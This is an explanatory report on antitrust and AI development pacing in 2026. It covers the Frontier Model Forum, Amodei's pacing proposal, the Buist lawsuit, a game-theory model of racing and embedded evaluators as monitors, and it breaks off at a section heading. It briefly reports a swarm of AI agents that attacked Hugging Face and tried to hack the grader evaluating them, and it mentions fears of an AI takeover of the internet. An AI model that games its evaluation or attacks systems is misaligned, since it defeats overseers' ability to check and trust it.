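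Nvidia's interest in AI prices is less clear. Cheap AI attracts more users, who need more chips, but a price war that bankrupted OpenAI could leave Nvidia paying on its $105 billion guarantee. Nvidia may therefore want developers to spend heavily on research but avoid ruinous discounts. Its financial ties to developers may grow more slowly. Infobae reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, promised to assess new investments and guarantees "rigorously" as the market matures.

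Developers can also weaken a hub by finding other suppliers. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic has computing deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single supplier could easily stop Anthropic from growing. Anthropic has also helped Amazon design its Trainium chips. This makes Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Amazon, because it can use those chips only through Amazon's cloud. Switching also takes time. The FTC found signs that OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. A threat to withhold supply could therefore still work for a year or more.

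### What the authorities have found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. The staff warned that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for partners to change suppliers, and give cloud providers sensitive information about companies they compete with. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

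Two of the commissioners objected even to the warnings. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but called that part of the report speculation and advised readers to skip it. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none qualified for investigation under merger law.

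The FTC's study was also poorly suited to detecting hub-and-spoke coordination. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, so no cloud provider in the study was a partner of both developers. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic and Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI came later. These newer ties give the authorities a reason to look again, but they do not prove coordination. To prove it, an investigator would need evidence like the toy executives' testimony, showing that one developer held back because a supplier had assured it that another would do the same.

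## Safety forums, information sharing and the 2026 proposals to slow down together

AI developers can learn one another's plans by talking directly, without going through a supplier. The leading American developers have discussed safety in a joint forum since 2023, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed that they slow down together. Exchanging plans is a facilitating practice, meaning anything that makes restraint easier to agree on, observe or enforce. But developers may also need to share information to stop a dangerous model from doing harm.

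### How knowing a rival's plans changes a decision

Suppose two developers can each release a new model in March or hold it back until July. The table gives one developer's profit, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival releases in March | Rival waits until July |
|---|---|---|
| Release in March | 8 | 14 |
| Wait until July | 5 | 10 |

If neither developer can see what the other is doing, both release in March, since each earns more that way whatever its rival does. Each makes $8 million, but if both had waited, each would have made $10 million. Suppose instead that they show each other their plans in January, while there is still time to change them. A developer that plans to release in March must then expect its rival to do the same, which cuts its expected profit from $14 million to $8 million, so it does better to wait. Neither has promised anything, but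 each can respond to a defection before the defector wins any customers.

The exchange fails if a developer shares false plans, for example by announcing a July date while quietly preparing for March. The oil companies faced the same problem with the sales figures they exchanged, so their 1937 draft called for an independent auditor.

Competition authorities worry most about information that concerns the future, identifies individual firms and stays private. Last year's sales help rivals detect past cheating, but next month's prices also help them settle on a common price. An industry total may show only that someone has cut prices, whereas figures for each firm show rivals whom to punish. Customers can use a public announcement to shop around, but they gain nothing from a private exchange.

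However, publishing information does not always protect customers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual producers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping buyers would bargain harder. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and they did not think higher costs explained the rise. The producers had been giving confidential discounts, and now each could see what the others gave.

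### What the safety forums share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attacks on their systems, and signs that a model could help someone cause serious harm. In April 2026 Anthropic started a narrower effort, Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they can find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic asks them to share what they learn.

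| What a developer could share | Value for safety | Value for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that defeats several models' safeguards | High, since others can block it | Very low |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | High, since others can test for it | Some, since it reveals how advanced the model is |
| The size and date of a planned training run | Some, since others can see whether a slowdown is holding | High |
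| A planned release date | Low | High |
| Prices and discounts | None | High |

The stated purposes of both forums fall within the first two rows. The US Justice Department and the FTC considered similar exchanges in 2014 and stated that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk. However, ProMarket, which covers competition policy, warns that members of a private alliance of large companies, which it nicknames the "AI Avengers", risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by sharing sensitive information and best practices without government oversight.

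Regular meetings may also aid tacit collusion, whatever is on the agenda. In the Exeter experiment, sellers who had exchanged messages kept their prices high after the messages stopped. Managers who meet to discuss software flaws could similarly come to understand how their rivals think about releases, and this would not show up in any record of the meeting.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

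In July 2026 the leading AI labs signed an open letter admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two developers choosing between March and July face this pressure because both would gain if everyone waited, but neither wants to wait alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before models became that powerful would, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

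- Embedded evaluators: each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

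Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second step raises the antitrust problem. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint at which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass agreed safety tests before continuing. Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used for training, how developers structure their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. These limits would restrict what goes into research, much as the oil companies restricted new refineries.

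Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the call within hours. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several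 weeks.

Amodei and Altman may disagree less about the law than these statements suggest. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane thought the talks needed no waiver. OpenAI and Amodei could both be right if joint safety work needs no waiver but a shared limit on training would.

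Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the companies were also planning an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. President Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law instead. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing, and it would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be following a statute rather than an agreement with one another.

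### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, or three times the loss they can prove. They also hope to represent other subscribers, but *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) notes that the court had not certified a class by early October.

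The subscribers accept that development should slow for safety, but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their alleged injury is that a slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements by executives and on press reports, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, while Tom's Hardware reports that they trace its start to the July letter. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as a sign of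 intent.

This inference is weaker than it looks. A company that asks for permission may not have acted yet, and OpenAI went ahead with safety talks, which may not have needed permission. The subscribers also call it acceptance that Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," but this could be a promise to slow down or an opinion about what the industry should do. He did promise to bring in outside evaluators as Anthropic had, but hiring evaluators does not in itself make any product worse.

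The subscribers still have more facts to rely on than the plaintiffs in *Twombly* did. If a judge reads the September exchange as an offer and an acceptance, the case falls into the contested middle ground between tacit and explicit collusion, where rivals communicate only to set up their restraint. Documents showing that the companies discussed how fast to develop their models during their weeks of private talks could move the case closer to explicit collusion.

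Proving a loss may be harder than proving an agreement. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $2 a month less for three months. Each subscriber would have lost $6 and could claim triple that, $18, so a class of 10 million could claim $180 million. But the subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the slowdown. That may be hard because the four companies and Meta kept releasing models through the autumn, and OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, weeks before Amodei's essay.

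The only reported ruling, which Mathur-Ashton covered in November, kept SpaceXAI in the case. It did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

### Two agreements among carmakers

Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of colluding over how well to clean their cars' exhaust. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to develop pollution controls only together, to share the patents without royalties, and to install the devices only on dates they had all accepted. Sharing the patents meant that a company that invented a better device could not profit from being the only one to have it.

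According to the government, the carmakers also tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices developed by outside firms, and the carmakers then promised their own for 1966. Competition from outsiders thus ended the delay before any prosecutor did. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting to breaking the law. They accepted a ban on agreeing among themselves when to install pollution controls, and had to license their existing patents to others free of charge.

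The European Commission reached a formal decision in a similar case in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets them inject more between refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed the size of these tanks and how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that they had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

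This was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement limited to technical development as a cartel. But it also told the carmakers that some of their joint work was acceptable, including a standard opening for the AdBlue tank and shared software for dosing the liquid. The standard opening let drivers refill anywhere and did not stop any company from building a cleaner car.

Both cases suggest that competition law covers more than prices. A pact to slow AI would differ from them because the developers would hold back capability, which customers want, to protect the public, whereas the German carmakers held back a feature that protected the public. The comparison would be closer if developers also agreed on how much to spend on safety. An agreed minimum would let any of them spend more, but if they all treated it as enough, they would be holding back protection as the carmakers did.

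### What US law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se and condemn them without examining their effects. They judge the others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks the choice of test would probably determine whether a pacing agreement was upheld, since a court that viewed it as a bare restriction on output would be unlikely to accept any safety justification.

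Two Supreme Court cases support that warning. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had barred one another from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The Court ruled the boycott illegal even though better pay might have improved the defence their clients received.

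Courts have treated private safety standards more favourably when the process is fair. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to permit plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, but it recognised that private standards can help consumers when experts judge the merits and the rules stop interested companies from controlling the result. Developers could therefore defend a safety checkpoint more easily if independent experts designed it.

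Holland & Knight suggests that developers invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects such joint ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities are liable only for actual damages, not treble damages. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a joint slowdown would.

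Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies said that case law had changed and that the guidelines' methods were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented.

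In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on replacement guidelines. The topics included information sharing and algorithmic pricing, according to the Justice Department. The comment period closed in April. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines, and they have announced no final version since.

The old guidelines would have helped AI developers very little. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes their "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. On the figures given earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 77 per cent of businesses' AI usage in 2025. A second zone covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. If the four companies in *Buist* collaborated,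 Meta would be the only other American frontier developer, so this zone would cover them only if officials counted enough Chinese developers as rivals. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

New guidelines would not stop private lawsuits either, because they only describe how the agencies intend to act. Developers need Congress to give them firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that the exemption had become part of the annual defence bill by September. It would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum already does, but not an agreement to develop more slowly.

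### Safety measure or cartel

Supporters of a safe harbour point out that a disaster would harm people who never bought an AI product. Customers cannot protect those people by switching to a safer developer, and a developer that slows down alone loses business without stopping its rivals. If only joint restraint reduces the risk, a law that forbids it protects subscribers while leaving everyone else in more danger. Holland & Knight accepts that the safety case is compelling and considers legislation important because existing legal protection is incomplete.

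Critics doubt the companies' motives or the results. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that new rules would burden start-ups and entrench Anthropic. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

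Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they want both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. These requests are consistent if the exemption is only meant to last until a law passes, but more suspicious if the companies want to keep it afterwards.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to regulation itself. In August, before Amodei's essay, he argued that a licensing agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected developers to wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits. If he is right, replacing a private agreement with a public agency would remove the cartel, but developers would still face delays.

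Motives are hard to prove, so the design of an agreement is a better guide. Letting outsiders check that developers were keeping to a slowdown would show whether they meant what they said, but a cartel also benefits from an auditor, so it matters more who receives the findings. If evaluators report a secret training run to a government, the public learns of a danger. Reporting it to the other developers would instead help them enforce a research cartel, as the oil companies' auditor was meant to help enforce sales quotas. Even a bare statement that everyone is complying lets each developer infer that no rival is about to leap ahead, which may make it less eager to cut prices.

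Evaluators must also be independent of the companies they check. The American Conservative questions whether METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, meets this standard. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. These ties are a reason to want several evaluators with different funders, but they are not evidence that METR's findings were wrong.

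A genuine safety agreement should also let newcomers join on terms they can afford. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend twice that on the same service. Rules that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would spare most small developers, but would still affect any that caught up with the leaders.

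Chinese developers face political conditions for joining. Amodei wants to slow their progress with export controls while American companies pace themselves. The state newspaper China Daily called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. Even if he excluded Chinese developers for national security reasons, the leading companies would still benefit commercially.

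Banning the exchange of prices and release dates is the clearest way to separate safety work from collusion, because developers can warn one another about a dangerous flaw without sharing either. Plans for future training runs are harder to exclude, since nobody can verify a slowdown without knowing about them. Developers could give these plans to evaluators or a government agency, who would be required to keep them secret. An agency could then order a developer to stop without telling its rivals why, although they might guess from a delayed release.

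A slowdown with an end date is a poor basis for a lasting cartel, because restraint tends to unravel when everyone knows which period is the last. This would also undermine a tacit slowdown, because each developer would prepare a large training run for the day it ended. A law or a binding contract could hold developers to the date. Holland & Knight describes the idea as pacing "until safety research catches up", which has no fixed end, so someone must decide when safety has caught up. If the developers decide this together, they will also be deciding how long to hold back from competing.

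## When a shared risk of disaster makes developers slow down

Developers might slow down without any agreement if each feared that a disaster would ruin it along with its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that fear would stop two profit-seeking firms from racing. They begin from the call for pacing in Amodei's September essay.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

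At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability, A, is the total of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold, the level of capability people can currently handle safely.

A disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster may strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more capable firm and continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

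Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. A firm that improves by 0.1 while its rival stands still then earns about 22 per cent more, but if both improve by 0.1, it earns only about 11 per cent more. Development costs nothing in the model.

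Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means staying level with the threshold, at speed g.

### Three ranges of risk

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, g is 1/2, and going any distance beyond the threshold brings the same constant hazard, λ. A hazard of 0.8 implies a 55 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. With a discount rate of r, a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current rate of profit, are worth

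- 1/[r − g(α − β)] if both firms pace for ever
- 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] if both race for ever.

The table uses r = 3.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster within one time unit of racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.38 | 0.40 | Either |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.36 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

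The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here. When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's speed rises by 1 − g. Each gains α per unit of its own extra progress and loses β per unit of its rival's, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both firms do better by racing. They cannot then sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races alone faces the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much.

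The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1 here. It is higher because a firm that decides alone cannot count on its rival to slow down too, so it weighs the danger against the full α. Above this cutoff, a firm that is ahead of a racing rival gains by temporarily dropping back to the threshold, so permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm would also not race against a rival that always paced, even if that rival never retaliated.

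Between the cutoffs, the firms are tacitly colluding, since each would race if it didn't expect its rival to respond by racing too. Above the upper cutoff, each firm would hold back even without that threat, so its restraint is ordinary prudence. An outsider who saw two developers slow down could not easily tell whether they were colluding or being prudent.

In many cases the danger would grow as the leader moved further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh handle this with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does. If R is that value, the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − α + β), and the same cutoffs apply.

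In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing. The leader's future profits are then worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This 1.5 per cent loss is enough to make the firm race.

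Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh rule out permanent pacing but not every form of restraint. They prove that constant racing is the only outcome if firms discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, that would require the sum of r and the hazard to exceed 5.

A shared danger may also fail to slow developers down if safety research has already fallen far behind. If the firms' models are already beyond the threshold, pacing would require them to pause until safety research catches up, and a disaster could strike in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.8 and the other values above, two equally capable firms would do better to keep racing if catching up took longer than about 0.1 time units.

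### Safety research, patience and self-improving AI

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing lasts. Where danger grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly. But it reduces the extra profit from racing by more than it reduces the danger.

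Patience matters less than it does in price collusion. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. If danger grows with distance, patient firms give more weight to the later, riskier stages of a race, which makes them more willing to pace. But patience can also support a riskier arrangement in which firms take turns developing beyond the threshold. In the middle range with a constant hazard, they can earn more this way than by pacing if r and the hazard add up to less than α.

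The model assumes a fixed top speed, but AI has begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If the top speed in the example doubled to 2 and safety research stayed at 1/2, the cutoffs would be 1.5 and 3, and a hazard of 0.8 would be too low to support pacing. It would still be too low if safety research also doubled its speed, because the cutoffs would then be 1 and 2. But self-improving AI may also be more dangerous, and a high enough hazard would make pacing possible again.

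### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and release them after a lag, L. Until a model is released, rivals cannot see it and it earns nothing.

A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the detection lag, L, is no longer than a limit, L*. With r = 3, L* is about 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. (These values come from solving the paper's equation and do not appear in the paper.) If the hazard is 0.8 and the lag is at its limit, the secret racer's lead would make its profits about 19 per cent higher than if the two firms were level.

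Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last no matter how short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it can last with a lag of any length. But whenever there is a lag, racing is also a possible outcome at every hazard level, under a weaker definition of equilibrium than the one used for the three ranges.

These limits cannot be converted into months. If r = 3 corresponded to a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, one time unit would be 15 years and a lag of 0.35 would be about five years. But racing firms' profits would then grow by only about 7 per cent a year, and AI revenue has been growing far faster.

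Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an unreleased model is harmless. Amodei describes the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face as trying to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them, which suggests that unreleased models can do harm. If models can cause a disaster before release, developers have to hold back their internal work as well as their launches.

### How well the assumptions fit

Because the risk depends only on the most capable model, a third developer that raced past the threshold would endanger everyone, no matter how slowly the other two moved. Those two would lose profits by slowing down without becoming any safer.

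Alberto argued in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that two American companies dominated the frontier, which would fit the model. Google has since become harder to leave out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and reports Google's claim that the last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

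The model also leaves out new competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers moved at half speed while Chinese developers moved at full speed, that lead would disappear within one to two years.

The example also assumes that both firms know where the threshold lies and how dangerous it is to cross. Suppose one developer puts the hazard at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. The less worried developer prefers to race whatever its rival does, which leaves the rival no reason to hold back, so both race. Developers struggle even to define their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revises the company's threshold for automated research for the second time since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

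The most doubtful assumption is that a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each disaster destroyed only half of their future profits, a hazard of 0.8 would have the same effect as 0.4 does in the model, and they would race. The Hugging Face attack did much less damage than that to OpenAI, which released its Astra model less than two months later. The more serious attack that Amodei fears might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but other people would bear much of it.

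Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they took society's losses into account. Legal liability could have the same effect by making firms pay for the harm. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability in place. If the winner of the race could expect a large final prize, firms would be less likely to slow down, but the model leaves this prize out.

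### Anthropic's revised pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

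Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now commits the company to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
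- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It then delays as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where a leader that is not too far beyond the threshold eventually holds back and lets its rival catch up, after which both firms pace. Under the policy, however, once Anthropic has lost its lead, it must delay only if it has strong evidence about every competitor's precautions. This requirement doesn't cover the most common situation, a close race between developers that know little about one another's safety work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. Since April the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other cases, without committing to do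 so.

It makes sense for a company in the middle range to drop an unconditional pledge to pause. A rival that knows Anthropic will pause regardless can race without fearing that Anthropic will race in response, which it still could under a conditional pledge. But the new policy encourages others to slow down only if they believe that Anthropic would notice their restraint and match it.

### The pauses of 2026

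Both leading developers slowed some of their work without waiting for each other. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

On 30 November Amodei announced three further measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Reuters reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used it to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in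 its internal systems.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is almost speechless at how inadequate he finds the offer. He imagines that self-improving AI might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits could provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

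The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits a developer in the middle range, which wants everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. But a company that wanted the law to restrain its competitors would make the same proposal. The Mythos delay began seven months before Amodei called for joint pacing, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without expecting others to follow.

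Outsiders cannot check the latest delay directly because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Competitors kept releasing models during the delay. Besides Google's Gemini 4 models, thezvi's *AI #196* lists two new OpenAI models in November, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. These launches are weaker evidence than they seem that nobody followed Anthropic's example. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind races until it draws level, so Google might act the same way whether or not it meant to pace later. OpenAI was already close to Anthropic, so in that equilibrium it would have slowed down sooner. But even firms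 that pace keep improving their models at the speed of safety research, and they may release them.

### Evaluators as monitors

Embedded evaluators could reveal hidden progress. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development, and Fudenberg and Koh agree that they could shorten or eliminate the delay before a rival learns that a developer is secretly racing. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to observe models during training, which is early enough for rivals to respond before a release.

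By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information. In November, METR published its finding about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which is the kind of information rivals would need.

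But developers also have reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture off limits, and evaluators on its lowest tier of access need its approval before they publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. thezvi concludes that the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised. The information a developer most wants to protect may also be what a rival would need to judge how fast that developer is moving.

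A developer that chose its own monitor could also look for a lenient one. In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators that AI companies don't own and that have no other significant business with them. They also asked that evaluators' pay never depend on their findings, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

Evaluators need access to more than one developer. If only Anthropic's progress were visible, other developers could respond quickly when it sped up, but Anthropic would still learn of their secret training runs too late. OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a statement from the US government, recommends similar steps across the industry.

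OpenAI has also suggested a more direct measure, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. In November it published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, and called on other developers to do the same. Regular figures from every developer could expose a sudden acceleration without revealing how anyone had achieved it. But developers would have to test their models on comparable text, and someone independent would have to check the results. The measure would also miss progress from later training on problems with checkable answers.

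## Winner-take-all stakes as a reason to defect

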